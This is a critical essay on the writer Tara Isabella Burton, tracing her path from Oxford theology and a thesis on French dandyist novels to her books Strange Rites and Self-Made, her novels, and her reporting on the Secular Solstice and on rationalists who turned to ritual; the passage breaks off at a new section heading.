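# Tara Isabella Burton: from theology scholarship to writing on religion in tech culture

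## From an Oxford doctorate to religion reporting

Tara Isabella Burton is an American novelist, journalist and critic with a doctorate in theology from Oxford. Most of her nonfiction is about what people believe and practise after drifting away from organised religion. Since 2018 her subjects have included people, many of them in Silicon Valley, who expect machines far more intelligent than humans and either dread or welcome them. She came to this subject through a question from her student years about what happens when humans claim for themselves the power of creation that Christians ascribe to God.

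The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason better and often worry about the danger of advanced AI. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. People in both talk a lot about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn became obsessed with it after leaving Bible school. She traced it to the Silicon Valley of the 1980s and 1990s in WNYC Studios' *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*. Burton's other large subject is the Nones, people who tell pollsters they belong to no religion. Many of them still believe in a higher power.

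In *An Interview with Tara Isabella Burton*, published by The Republic of Letters, Burton said she has had "the same few obsessions since college", including the relation of art to God and what it means to create oneself. Her early work supports this, although writers often see more order in their careers in retrospect than there was at the time.

### Theology as an undergraduate

Burton took her first degree in theology at Oxford, and soon afterwards defended the subject in The Atlantic. In *Study Theology, Even If You Don't Believe in God*, Burton (2013) described the course as completely secular. One classmate arrived intending to become a priest and left an atheist, and another, who had been a militant atheist, was by then considering the priesthood. She estimated the age of ancient Near Eastern settlements from their building patterns, compared gospel passages in Greek with Jewish wisdom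 literature, analysed a fourteenth-century Byzantine liturgy and read *The Brothers Karamazov*.

In the essay, Burton argued against the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in a 2007 letter to a newspaper had doubted that theology had any real content. She replied that historians and scholars of comparative religion look at events from outside, while a student of theology learns to look at them "from within". Her example was the Arian controversy of the fourth century. Historians usually describe it as a quarrel over whether Christ was fully equal to God the Father; Burton presented it as a quarrel over whether God is powerful first and loving second, or the other way round. Some believers were ready to kill or die over such points, which look like hair-splitting to most modern people. She therefore wanted to understand how a monk's idea of God changed the way he saw himself, other people, nature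 and his own death, which she said "requires not faith, but empathy".

Four days later, the atheist blog Why Evolution Is True published a hostile reply, *The Atlantic gives the world's worst advice* (2013). The blogger had spent two years reading theology and found the best arguments for why a good God permits natural evil no more convincing than the worst. This mostly misses Burton's point, since she had defended theology as a way to understand believers and had not addressed whether their doctrines were true. A better objection would be that good intellectual historians already do what she describes. Still, the exchange shows a limit of her approach that matters for everything she wrote later. Explaining from within why a belief makes sense to a Byzantine mystic, or to a programmer who thinks AI may kill everyone, does not settle whether the belief is correct.

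### The thesis on dandies and decadents

Burton stayed at Oxford for a doctorate at Trinity College, on the university's Clarendon scholarship for graduate students, and received the degree in 2017, according to Writer's Digest's *Tara Isabella Burton*. Her thesis was *Narrative dandyism: the theology of creation in the French decadent-dandyist novel 1845-1907* (2017).

In this literature, a dandy is a man who treats himself as his chief work of art, including his clothes, his manner, and above all his composure. The poet Charles Baudelaire said that a dandy should live in front of a mirror. For the novelist Jules Barbey d'Aurevilly, the dandy surprises others but never shows surprise himself. The Decadents were French writers, mostly active in the late nineteenth century, who preferred the artificial to the natural and wrote in a deliberately mannered style, partly in reaction to Émile Zola's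 realism. Burton told The Republic of Letters that she borrowed the term "decadent-dandyist" from the scholar Rhonda Garelick so that she could treat the earlier dandy writers and the later Decadents together. The best-known of the novels is *À Rebours* (1884) by Joris-Karl Huysmans. Its hero, the aristocrat Des Esseintes, retires from the world to a house he has filled with artificial plants and animals, and orders a live turtle to be encrusted with gemstones, which kills it.

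Decadence and dandyism belong in a theology faculty because they challenge the Christian teaching that God made the world, including human beings, and found it good. Des Esseintes calls nature a "withered old crone" and sets about replacing her. To a believer, that also condemns nature's maker. The dandy goes further by claiming to have made himself, and so denies that anyone created him. Burton made this connection while still a doctoral student, in her Los Angeles Review of Books review *French Decadent Tales by Stephen Romer*, where she called the Decadents' idea of artistic creation "the dark mirror of divine creation".

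She found that some artists turn the impulse on themselves. In a story by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, a retired actor named Chaudval realises that he has played other people's passions for half a century and never felt one. He decides to acquire remorse, sets a fire that kills hundreds of Parisians, and waits for his conscience to torment him, but he cannot recognise the despair that consumes him as the emotion he wanted. Other artists work on another person. Barbey's ageing Don Juan boasts that he caused a frightened girl's hysterical pregnancy without touching her. In Villiers's novel *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), a dandy and a scientist build a perfect mechanical woman, and the scientist maintains that her life hardly differs from the organic kind, being only "a little more dependent on electricity". Collectors such as Des Esseintes try to remake their surroundings.

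In the thesis, Burton argued that these writers both present and undermine the fantasy of the self-made artist. They doubt that self-making is possible, because the dandy who thinks himself the author of his life is a character in someone else's story. They also doubt that it is moral, because he treats other people as "raw canvas" and denies them agency. In the last part, which is constructive theology, Burton proposed a "kenotic" novel, from *kenosis*, the Greek word for self-emptying that theologians use for Christ's taking human form. Its author would give himself to the characters and the reader instead of projecting himself onto them.

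Burton's reading of these books as concerned with sin and salvation has support in the texts, although many readers have taken them for the celebrations of wickedness that they appear to be. She quoted one such reader, Robert Irwin, who found in Barbey's stories a celebration of aristocratic pride. The plots favor her reading, since dandies end as murderers or suicides and collectors lose the thing they wanted, but they don't settle the matter, because a gruesome ending can be one more thrill. The vocabulary is better evidence. Barbey keeps comparing his seducer to the devil, and several of the writers, including Huysmans, were or became serious Catholics, though Burton conceded that many mixed their Catholicism with occultism and contempt for the clergy. The authors themselves put sin and salvation in these texts. When Burton writes about people who never mention God, the theological terms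 are her own, and she needs more evidence that they fit.

### Travel writing from the Caucasus

Burton also worked as a journalist during these years. She lived in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, on and off for almost a decade, reported on the Caucasus, took travel assignments and ghostwrote romance novels to pay for graduate school. In 2012 she won the Shiva Naipaul Memorial Prize, which The Spectator had just revived. The magazine awards it for acute observation of a culture foreign to the writer and says it is not interested in conventional travel writing. Tan reports in *The Spectator's new Shiva Naipaul Prize winner* that the judges had 150 entries from 22 countries.

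Burton's winning essay, *Tbilisi* (2012), opens with a landlady assuring her that the power is out all over town, while a casino's neon lights up the river bank. Most of the essay describes, without mockery, what the city's people believe about their country. They speak of "the mountains" as somewhere essentially Georgian, and at least half the folk songs Burton hears outside her window are about them, yet nobody she meets in Tbilisi has ever been there. This is a small example of the contrast in her thesis, which involves a natural world that city people have largely made up.

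Burton's assignments were increasingly about religion. Religion News Service, an American nonprofit news agency, later wrote that they had included following a female hermit into the remote Caucasus, obtaining love amulets from Islamic shamans in Turkey and holding signs with street preachers in Las Vegas.

### Explaining belief at Vox

In 2017, while finishing her dissertation, Burton left academia for Vox, an American news site known for explaining the background to current events. She was its first full-time religion correspondent. Writing in the Jesuit magazine America, McKinless (2018) described Burton's job as translating religious stories for a largely secular audience.

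A good example is Vox's *The prosperity gospel, explained*, which Burton wrote in September 2017. Joel Osteen, a Texas preacher with an estimated fortune of more than $50 million, had just drawn public fury for seeming slow to open his enormous church to people fleeing Tropical Storm Harvey. Burton asked where Americans got the idea that God rewards faith with money, and spent little time on whether Osteen deserved the anger. She traced the idea to three sources. The first was New Thought, a nineteenth-century movement whose followers believed that the individual is divine and that mental energy, rightly directed, has material results. One of its writers, Ralph Waldo Trine, told readers to "see yourself in a prosperous condition". The second was the Protestant habit of treating hard work and its rewards as signs of God's favour. Here she relied on the sociologist Max Weber, while noting that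 scholars still dispute his history. The third was Pentecostalism, whose adherents expect God to act visibly in the present, through healing or speaking in tongues, and so can easily expect him to help with money too. The article helps a secular reader see why a person with little money might give some of it to a rich preacher. The believer regards the gift as both an act of faith and an investment, with a "hundredfold" return that preachers find promised in the Gospel of Mark.

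Most of that history rests on documented connections. Charles Fillmore, for instance, was a New Thought mystic who founded a church and in 1936 rewrote Psalm 23 to begin "The Lord is my banker". The article is weaker on Donald Trump. Two of the six faith leaders invited to pray at his inauguration preached the prosperity gospel, which is a real link. But Burton cited a 2006 poll in which only 17 percent of American Christians identified with the movement, and she admitted that it could hardly explain an election. She still suggested that Trump may have embraced New Thought by picturing the White House before anyone else did. Her only evidence was a resemblance, and plenty of ambitious people picture themselves winning.

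Her report on evangelicals and King Cyrus, which Religion & Politics summarised in *The Biblical Story the Christian Right Uses to Defend Trump* (2018), examines a belief that outsiders tend to dismiss as hypocrisy. In the Bible, Cyrus is a Persian ruler who does not worship the God of Israel but unknowingly carries out his will. Evangelical leaders who cast Trump in this role could admit his history with women and still hold that God had chosen him to restore a Christian America. Burton called this "vessel theology" and showed that it is coherent and has a basis in scripture. It is harder to know whether the Cyrus story led these leaders to support Trump or whether they turned to it after deciding to support him.

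After writing about churches, she covered gyms in a September 2018 interview that RealClearReligion excerpted as *'CrossFit Is My Church'* (2018). The interview started from a 2012 Pew Research Center study, which found that a fifth of Americans, and a third of those under 30, claimed no religion. She interviewed Casper ter Kuile, a researcher at Harvard Divinity School who had studied where young people find ritual and community outside churches. In a passage that The American Conservative reprinted, he told her that people join for their weight or their muscles, "but they stay for the community".

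The argument about CrossFit differs from the one about Osteen. It claims only that CrossFit does for its members some of what a church does, not that it descends from one. The resemblance is worth noting, but it proves less, because a choir or a regiment also does some of what a church does. Pew had also found that many of the unaffiliated were not looking for a religion at all. Ter Kuile replied that they still wanted the things religion used to provide, which may be true, though people who aren't religious also want friends. Christianity Today (2020) later considered the interview the starting point for *Strange Rites*, Burton's first nonfiction book.

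She left Vox to finish that book, having found that she was happier writing at length than writing short pieces for the web. Religion News Service then took her on as a columnist covering millennials, spirituality and the Nones. The agency said that the Nones made up 24 percent of Americans at the time and "overwhelmingly" believed in some higher power. In 2018 she also wrote a column on the Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony without God that rationalists celebrate.

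### Burton's own Christianity

Burton is a practising Christian. In an essay for the magazine America, Burton (2019) wrote that she became one in her late twenties, and described this as a discovery more than a decision. She had been used to taking a little from several traditions and now had to pick one. She reasoned that if Christ really rose from the dead, nothing else mattered except as it reflected that "one hideous, impossible truth".

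*I Spent Years Searching for Magic—I Found God Instead*, another essay Burton wrote that autumn, describes what she had given up. As a graduate student in theology, she would have called herself a mild sort of Episcopalian but was at heart "thoroughly pagan". She had understood magic as a bargain in which a person gives something up and the world bends to her wishes. It offered the promise that life meant something, but no account of what. In Christianity she found a particular event at a particular time and place, and a debt that Christ had already paid, which left nothing to bargain over. She allowed that for other people magic is a way of building something.

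Burton was still a student when she reviewed the Decadents and saw blasphemy in the artist's wish for total control. By her own later account, she was not an orthodox believer at the time. Her faith therefore did not produce her criticism of self-creation, although it later gave her firmer ground for it.

Burton's parish in 2020 was the Episcopal Church of St. Ignatius of Antioch in New York, which uses an old and elaborate liturgy. In *Christianity Gets Weird*, published in The New York Times that year, she counted herself among the "Weird Christians", mostly young and online, who return to old forms of worship to escape what she called "the liberal-capitalist faith in individualism". They are equally impatient with churches that play down miracles and with the white evangelical alliance of nationalism, free markets and the Republican Party. She also told Church Times in 2020 that Christianity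 has been at its best when "a bit counter-cultural".

Burton is not nostalgic for the Middle Ages. She admitted to The Republic of Letters that she probably has "a conservative streak", but added that letting caste or class define a person is anti-human and anti-Christian. She disputes the beliefs that choosing for oneself is good whatever one chooses and that our desires are authentically our own, since we pick up so many of them from other people and from advertisements. Readers without any religion can check against their own experience whether desires are picked up this way. But readers who doubt that God exists have little reason to accept, as more than a metaphor, the claim that people who remake themselves are usurping the work of God.

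## The books and their common argument

Burton's first nonfiction book, *Strange Rites* (2020), describes what Americans who have drifted from organised religion believe and do instead. Her second, *Self-Made* (2023), takes a historical approach to the same subject, explaining how people since the Renaissance came to think of themselves as their own creators. She told The Republic of Letters that she wanted the second book to follow up the first and work out what the "religion of modernity" is, if there is one.

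### How people assemble a religion

*Strange Rites* starts with the Nones, people with no religious affiliation. They made up nearly 40 percent of American adults born after 1990, and many of them reported practices that could broadly be called religious, according to Rebecca Tuhus-Dubrow's review in The Nation. People who call themselves Christians also mix beliefs. A review by the sociologist Campbell (2020) repeats Burton's figure that 60 percent of self-described Christians believe in at least one of astrology, reincarnation, psychics and spiritual energy in physical objects. Burton called everyone who combines beliefs like this the "Remixed". One of them might go to a Presbyterian service now and then, light candles for the Jewish Sabbath and meditate with an app.

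She needed a definition of religion that covered this, and she built one from the work of the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Peter Berger and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. In her definition, a religion provides meaning, purpose, community and ritual. Wolfe (2020), in *The Sins and Virtues of New Religions*, explains how Burton uses these terms. Meaning is a way of telling good from evil and a sense of what life is about. Purpose is one's own part in that. Community is the people one relies on, and ritual is how they mark the passing of time together, for instance when they mourn or a child comes of age. The definition doesn't mention God, and the four things can come from different places. Somebody can find community among the fans of a novel, purpose in politics and ritual in a yoga class.

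Burton called this kind of religion "intuitional", because its followers trust their own feelings over any creed or clergy. Americans have long practised it. The Transcendentalists around Ralph Waldo Emerson set the self against society, and the Spiritualists of the same century tried to contact the dead without going through a church. She thinks two newer things have made it dominant. One is the internet, which she compares to the printing press. Just as print let Protestants read the Bible for themselves, the internet lets people find others with the same unusual interest and rewrite the text that brought them together. Harry Potter fans wrote their own versions of the story and eventually more or less excluded its author, J. K. Rowling, from the fandom. A few women, known as the "Snapewives", came to believe they had a real relationship with one of the characters.

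The other is consumer capitalism. People who choose films and partners to suit themselves see little reason to accept an entire creed, and companies sell them parts of one. Instructors at SoulCycle, a chain of indoor cycling studios, tell riders that they were "created by a purpose, for a purpose". Goop, the actress Gwyneth Paltrow's wellness company, sells a $185 singing bowl.

Burton sees this as a response to the failure of institutions rather than as vanity. In Hope in Source's *Very Online (Strange Rites)* (2020), she called it normal and even rational. In her account, Americans no longer trust their universities, press, doctors or politicians, so they trust their gut. This explains why people leave institutions better than it explains why they choose particular alternatives, such as SoulCycle.

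### The techno-utopians of Silicon Valley

In the last part of the book, Burton asks which movement might become America's new civil religion, the shared public faith that mainline Protestantism once supplied. She considers social justice activists, a reactionary right whose members she calls "atavists", and techno-utopians. David Zahl noted in Christianity Today that the techno-utopians, who own the platforms where the other two groups fight, have the fewest followers and by far the most money.

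Patheos' *The Old Gods or the New?* describes this part most fully. Burton uses "Californian ideology" for a set of beliefs she finds among Silicon Valley's leaders, citing the investor Peter Thiel and Elon Musk as examples. They look to science for answers to the fears that people used to take to God. They treat death as a technical problem, and some of the wealthy ones have funded efforts to solve it. One approach is cryopreservation, or freezing a corpse in the hope that it can later be revived. Another is uploading, or copying the contents of a mind to a computer. The Gospel Coalition adds a third from the same chapter, parabiosis, an experimental treatment in which an old body receives young blood. The ideology's philosophy combines Stoicism and Zen Buddhism with the teaching of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who wants people to learn their own biases and correct for them.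 Its politics are libertarian, since people whose businesses depend on disruption want few rules.

This clearly supplies meaning and purpose. In this view, the world's problem is that bodies wear out and brains make mistakes, and people's task is to improve themselves and build the machines that will fix both. Community and ritual are harder to find. The best example of a ritual is the Secular Solstice, which Burton had written about in 2018, but it is a rationalist celebration, and billionaires who want to live forever may never have attended one.

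Burton's boldest claim is that techno-utopians and social justice activists want the same thing. Both "valorize transcendence, not off the material plane but rather within it", and whoever overcomes biology or prejudice achieves "a kind of earthly divinity". Tuhus-Dubrow accepted some of the comparisons, agreeing that uploading resembles the survival of the soul and that the Singularity, a predicted moment when humans and technology fully merge, resembles the end of days. She objected to Burton's claim that techno-utopians see the body as the source of "moral evil". They would have to think of ageing as wicked, and they mostly seem to think of it as a defect to be repaired. The difference matters to a theologian because evil in the Christian sense calls for repentance.

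Moringiello draws the same comparison in a review also called *Strange Rites*, pointing out that Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil explicitly present their movement in their writing as an improvement on traditional religion.

Burton told Hope in Source that Thiel, like the Snapewives, is an extreme case she chose because it is illustrative, and that far more people take part in milder ways. Extreme cases are a fair way to show what a belief looks like in its strongest form, but they can't show that it is widespread among the people who write software in Silicon Valley, many of whom may want a good salary and an interesting problem. To show that, she would need something like the Pew surveys she used for the Nones.

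She also criticizes the ideology itself. She told the same interviewer that she is wary of the tech industry's enthusiasm for the freedom of "a certain kind of smart person". She called the objective, rational observer "a pleasant fiction", because even someone who corrects many cognitive biases still thinks with a body and in a language he learned from other people. This is an objection to anyone who claims to have reached a neutral point of view. A rationalist could answer that he only hopes to make fewer mistakes than before, as the name LessWrong suggests.

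### Whether the label "religion" fits

Moringiello, who teaches Catholic studies in Chicago, agreed with Burton's general thesis but was disappointed. If a religion is whatever provides meaning, purpose, community and ritual, he wrote, then "almost anything can be a religion". Some people get all four from the New York Mets, the stock market, the military or life in a college dormitory. He guessed that Burton had picked her cases because they are what graduates of selective colleges encounter.

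Campbell avoids this problem by treating Burton's four elements as matters of degree and asking how far something functions as a religion in a particular person's life. Even a medieval parish was never anyone's only source of all four. On this reading, Mets fandom provides strong community and ritual but little meaning, because a baseball season, unlike social justice activism or techno-utopianism, contains no account of good and evil.

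Read this way, the definition is stricter than Moringiello suggests. But Marxists and many environmentalists also meet it, and people usually call their beliefs ideologies. To show that "religion" is the better word, Burton needs further evidence, such as descent from an actual religion or followers who talk about becoming gods. *Strange Rites* has some of this evidence in its chapters on witchcraft and its history of New Thought, but little for SoulCycle. One reviewer quoted by Book Marks complained that Burton misses how ironically many fans treat their devotion, and Moringiello's friends call their workouts a religion at least partly as a joke.

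Burton defends her use of the word "religion" by pointing to the questions it leads readers to ask. She told Hope in Source that conservatives like to dismiss social justice activism as a cult. She wanted these readers to ask what a religion is, what hunger this one satisfies and where its members think evil comes from. Those questions are worth asking about any movement, even if the reader decides it isn't a religion.

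Tuhus-Dubrow made a different complaint, which I think is more damaging for a writer who had promised in The Atlantic to study belief from within. She compared the book with William James's *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), in which James let believers describe their inner lives and looked for an attitude that was "solemn, serious, and tender". Burton hardly mentions religious feeling, and attributes only a handful of quotations to interviews. Her own experience partly answers the complaint. She told Hope in Source about her past with witchcraft and fandom, and about close friends who are practising witches or polyamorous. She mentioned nobody from Silicon Valley, so firsthand knowledge is most lacking in the part of the book that makes the largest claims. She talked to people much closer to that world for *Rational Magic* in The New Atlantis.

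Burton more or less concedes Moringiello's point about class, saying in the same conversation that wellness culture depends on having time and money to spare. Wolfe liked the book and recognised herself as one of the Remixed. But she thought Burton raised the lack of economic and ethnic diversity in some of these groups and then hardly pursued it, because Burton was trying to cover too much in 250 pages.

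Burton ends by calling all three would-be civil religions "pagan" because their followers find the sacred inside the world. In *Strange Rites in a Spiritual Wilderness*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, Micah Meadowcroft objected that these pagans still use Christian language and build their beliefs from the remains of Christianity. *Self-Made* largely supports this objection, because its history begins with two Christians.

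### From Pico's Adam to Max More

In *Self-Made*, Burton argues that modern people have taken over one of God's acts, the making of human beings, and that many of them have acknowledged it. This claim is narrower and easier to check than her claim in *Strange Rites* that some activities do what a church does.

Burton explained the argument's starting point in *How the Idea of Being "Self-Made" Arose* (Current Affairs, 2023). In the medieval view, roughly, God made people for a purpose outside themselves, and their place as king, peasant or neighbour was part of his creation. Enlightenment writers such as Montesquieu attacked this view with stories in which a foreigner visits Europe and finds its customs absurd. If rank is only custom, it isn't part of who someone really is. Burton thinks people gradually came to believe instead that what we want makes us who we are.

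The first of Burton's self-makers is Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a young Italian nobleman who rewrote Genesis in his *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486). In his version, God has used up his gifts by the time he gets to Adam, so he gives him no fixed nature and tells him to "fashion yourself in the form you may prefer". Adam can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the angels. Because God gives Adam this power willingly, Burton describes Pico's humans as God's co-creators.

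In 1500 Albrecht Dürer, a German goldsmith's son, painted himself facing the viewer with one hand raised, the way icons showed Christ. His monogram, A.D., also stands for *anno domini*. Burton reads the picture as a claim that the artist resembles God because he too creates. She also calls Dürer "the inventor of the selfie", a line quoted in *The self-creation myth* (Cunliffe, 2023). But Christians had long thought that they should model themselves on Christ, and a devout painter could have meant no more than that. Burton's case is stronger for the scholars around Dürer, who described the genius as a kind of demigod whose talent gave him a truer nobility than birth could.

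George "Beau" Brummell, the English dandy of the early nineteenth century, had no talent comparable to Dürer's painting. He was, Burton told The Republic of Letters, "very good at being Beau Brummell". Tradesmen gave him clothes on credit because other people would buy whatever he wore. Though middle-class, he outshone the Prince of Wales, first his friend and later his enemy, by belonging to what Burton calls an aristocracy of style. She overstates his influence when she says that his choice of hat directly caused North America's beaver population to plummet, since Europeans had been trapping beavers for hats long before he was born.

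Brummell stands for what Burton calls the aristocratic model of self-making, which she associates with Europe. In this model, a few people have a special quality that nobody can define. In the democratic, American model, anyone can join the higher class by working hard. Her best example is Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, became a famous orator and lectured on self-made men. Burton says the two models differ more in emphasis than in kind, and that they moved closer together once Americans began to think success depends on how much a person wants it.

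That change came with New Thought, the movement behind the prosperity gospel. New Thought followers often pictured the energy they hoped to direct as something like electricity. Burton finds the two models combined in old Hollywood, where a star had both a mysterious "it" and the help of a studio marketing department. In WPR's *How personal branding became an American religion*, she described an advertisement from around 1928 for a correspondence course in personal magnetism, according to which all readers already had this quality but fewer than one in a thousand could use it. She also mentioned that Norman Vincent Peale, who wrote *The Power of Positive Thinking*, was the Trump family's pastor. This is better evidence of Donald Trump's debt to New Thought than the resemblance she had relied on at Vox.

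The last step is technological. In 1968 Stewart Brand opened the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the Californian counterculture, with the words "We are as gods and might as well get good at it". Burton wanted to call her book *We Are As Gods*, but the title was rejected. Max More was a leader of the Extropians, transhumanists who from the late 1980s looked forward to overcoming death and every other natural limit. Burton says that in More's thought humans no longer share God's work but replace him. This step connects directly with the people in her later reporting. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* lists Yudkowsky among the hundred or so members of an early mailing list, along with More and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk.

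### Self-divinization and magical transhumanism

Burton links all these figures through an idea she calls self-divinization. It means treating self-creation as taking part in God's act of creation, as Pico did, or as replacing it, as More did. The evidence for this link is fairly good, because Pico, Brand and the dandy writers themselves compared people to gods, as when Barbey d'Aurevilly called the dandy a "miniature god".

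The argument is weaker for ordinary people. Anne Strainchamps, who interviewed Burton for WPR, doubted that the average person with a personal brand wants to become godlike. Burton replied with the history of New Thought and pointed to advertisements that tell customers to "find the goddess within you". She thinks the idea has become so normal that no one notices it. She may be right, but this history mostly explains where the slogan came from, and customers who buy the products may not believe it.

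Her second term, magical transhumanism, is the belief that desire is an energy in the universe that people can harness to become divine. "Desire makes reality run," she told The Republic of Letters. This describes New Thought exactly, and it also describes people today who try to "manifest" money by picturing it. It fits the Extropians much less well. Someone who has paid to have his head frozen expects a technician to revive him, and his desire to live won't help if the technique fails.

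Burton's partial answer is that desire can work through other people. A man says he is a billionaire, investors believe him and give him money, and he becomes one. She thinks the dandy and the entrepreneur both succeed this way, by directing other people's desires and attention. This is a sensible account of fame and finance, and it may well explain how a technology company with no product raises its first hundred million dollars. But it works only for things that depend on belief, and death does not. New Thought and the Extropians share the wish to become godlike, but the magic is mainly in New Thought.

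Burton calls *Self-Made* a "very, very loose adaptation" of her thesis. She kept the dandy and the idea that he makes himself in competition with God. She also kept the moral objection that he uses other people as his material, and made it political. Gabriele D'Annunzio began as a Decadent novelist, became a war hero and, after the First World War, ruled a disputed Adriatic city for over a year, with poetry readings and fireworks. Mussolini admired him and spoke of the crowd as clay in an artist's hands. In America, this contempt for ordinary people took the milder form of a belief that the poor have only themselves to blame. In the closing passage, which Nathan Robinson read aloud to her for Current Affairs, Burton says that the promise of self-creation offers real liberation but has repeatedly divided people into those who shape their destinies and those who "deserve nothing". Women, the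 poor, disabled people and people of colour, she says, invariably end up in the second group.

In an epilogue passage quoted in Overdue's *Self Made (2023)*, she therefore calls "I am whoever I want to be" the wrong answer. Her alternative is less definite. She told The Republic of Letters that people should practise discernment, weighing each desire without assuming it is either authoritative or dangerous. Critics mostly enjoyed the book's anecdotes, though one reviewer in Book Marks' *Self-Made* found "few surprises".

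### The novels

Burton regards fiction as her real vocation. She says it works best for questions that have no formal solution, when she has reached the limits of what she can work out intellectually. Her characters have theories, but their crushes and grudges get in the way. She thinks most of her novels are about sin, by which she means the way wanting the wrong things distorts how people see the world.

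In *Social Creature* (2018), Louise, who is nearly thirty and scraping by in New York, becomes the companion of Lavinia, a rich young woman who lives for parties and for the photographs of them. Louise kills her, then makes her seem alive by posting from her phone. The novel brings self-invention, a theme of Burton's thesis on dandies, into the smartphone era. Louise does become somebody new, but she depends on Lavinia's money, friends and death to do so.

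*The World Cannot Give* (2022) is more critical of religious believers, Burton's own side. Laura arrives at a boarding school in Maine longing for transcendence and is captivated by Virginia, the fiercely religious leader of the chapel choir. Virginia believes in God and despises the modern world, but her faith is also a way to be more remarkable than everyone else. In the novel, old liturgy and strict doctrine can serve the religion of the self very well, though a reader of *Strange Rites* might suppose that they protect people from it.

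*Here in Avalon* (2024) is about two sisters in New York. Rose has a tidy life, with a job at a self-help start-up and a fiancé in technology, while Cecilia has never settled into anything. When Cecilia disappears with a mysterious cabaret troupe that travels the city's waterways by boat, Rose goes looking for her and begins to feel drawn to the troupe herself. In her essays Burton can say both that the longing for enchantment is real and that people who sell it are often charlatans, but in the novel Rose has to decide whether to join the troupe.

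## Reporting on rationalists and postrationalists

### A solstice in Manhattan

In December 2018 Burton joined about a hundred people in a midtown Manhattan theatre for the Secular Solstice, which she described in *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice* for Religion News Service. The participants turned east, south, west and north to consecrate the room. They sang together, listened to speeches by a bearded man in a black robe, and put out LED candles one by one while reflecting on death. They stood and called out "I am here" as a promise to improve the world for later generations. Some songs were cheerful, such as "Here Comes the Sun". In another, the singer described what various kinds of burial would do to his body and ended by hoping that science might defeat death.

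Rationalists and effective altruists attended in large numbers. Many told Burton they had come to "hack into the good of religion", meaning that they wanted its company, shared values and hope for the future without believing in God. One said that the previous year's event had turned a group of strangers into a community. Burton took this seriously in her account, which does not mention AI. She called the songs that everyone knew "a secular answer to a hymnal or prayer book", and asked her readers which hours and places they set apart in their own lives.

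Burton described the same evening again in "Rational Magic", an essay in the spring 2023 issue of The New Atlantis, but this account was both bleaker and funnier. The candles now stood for superstitions, and one of them wouldn't go out. The audience was supposed to sit in total darkness and contemplate death, the non-existence of God and the one remaining hope, which was to support "quixotic" research into prolonging life. This doesn't contradict the column, but it leaves out the Beatles and the strangers who became a community. In 2018 Burton had used the solstice to show that rationalists wanted to keep something of religion, whereas in 2023 she used it to illustrate a subculture "ostensibly dedicated to the destruction of all thoughts non-rational", which makes its members' later interest in magic look more surprising.

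The history of the ceremony fits her first version better. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that Raymond Arnold, a Catholic turned humanist, held the first one in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. LessWrong was then about two years old. Rationalists had been inventing rituals almost from the start, so for those who later took up Tarot, the change was smaller than "Rational Magic" suggests.

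### From better thinking to "woo"

Burton's essay begins with the rationalists' hope to "raise the sanity waterline", that is, to spread habits of thought that make superstitions hard to keep up. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous critique, explains the plan largely in Yudkowsky's own words. Rationalists distinguish epistemic rationality, believing what is true, from instrumental rationality, acting to get what one wants. Yudkowsky thought the first would bring most of the second with it. He wrote to the New York group in 2011 that "through rationality we shall become awesome", and he expected clearer thinkers to give money more sensibly, for instance to preventing existential risks instead of to dog shelters. Of these risks, he worried most about a hostile AI.

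A former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, founded in Oxford in 2011, told Burton that he had never had a more exciting time in his career. He later felt that the movement was fitting lively people into a "slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing".

Tyler Alterman, once the centre's director of growth, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had screened possible friends by asking whether they would make good allies in work on existential risk. He thought clear thinking required such sacrifices, until depression and a stress-related stomach illness left him unable to work for several years. He then decided that the creative activities he had dismissed as useless were what sustained him. He also came to believe that intuition is a powerful way to find out what is true. This second claim is much larger, and Burton reports it without testing it. A rationalist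 could accept it if someone showed which intuitions tend to be right.

Leah Libresco Sargeant used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches rationalist techniques, and is now a Catholic. She told Burton that rationalists called longings like Alterman's "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt and other things that aren't food, which is often a sign that the body lacks a nutrient. On this view, a rationalist drawn to Tarot probably does need something, though perhaps not Tarot itself.

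The comparison explains why people who think astrology is false might still want to know why it appeals to them. It doesn't identify the nutrient, which for Sargeant turned out to be God and for Alterman seems to have been friendship and creative work. At this point in the margins of his copy of the New Atlantis essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs quoted C. S. Lewis, who argued that a man's hunger doesn't prove he will get bread, but does prove that he lives in a world where food exists. A sceptic would answer that people also long to see the dead again, and that a longing can come from evolution or upbringing even if nothing exists to satisfy it.

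Burton's subjects call themselves postrationalists or, jokingly, "this part of Twitter". They are a loose online group, many of them former rationalists or effective altruists, who turned to ritual, myth and spiritual practice. One pseudonymous member described the project to Burton as "how do you get the sacred without violence". Some practise Vajrayana Buddhism, and others use Tarot or try "shadow work", which combines psychological and spiritual self-examination. Some perform rituals designed by an artist, Rebecca Fox, who calls them "psychospiritual technology". Leverage Research, a think tank funded by Peter Thiel that hired many rationalists, studied how energy healers and mesmerists might influence people through nonverbal cues.

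John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto whom many of these people admire, gave Burton the best argument for the change. He thinks that rationalists have reduced reason to computation, whereas ancient philosophers tied it to wisdom, imagination and practice. In his view, becoming wise takes a community that will put up with a person for a long time, and people are most likely to find one in a tradition. Jacobs agreed, and remarked that Christian thinkers had been saying this for two thousand years. He had already objected to the rationalists' programme on related grounds. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, he thinks people understand the world by replacing bad prejudices with good ones, and that removing biases is not enough.

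### Practice without belief

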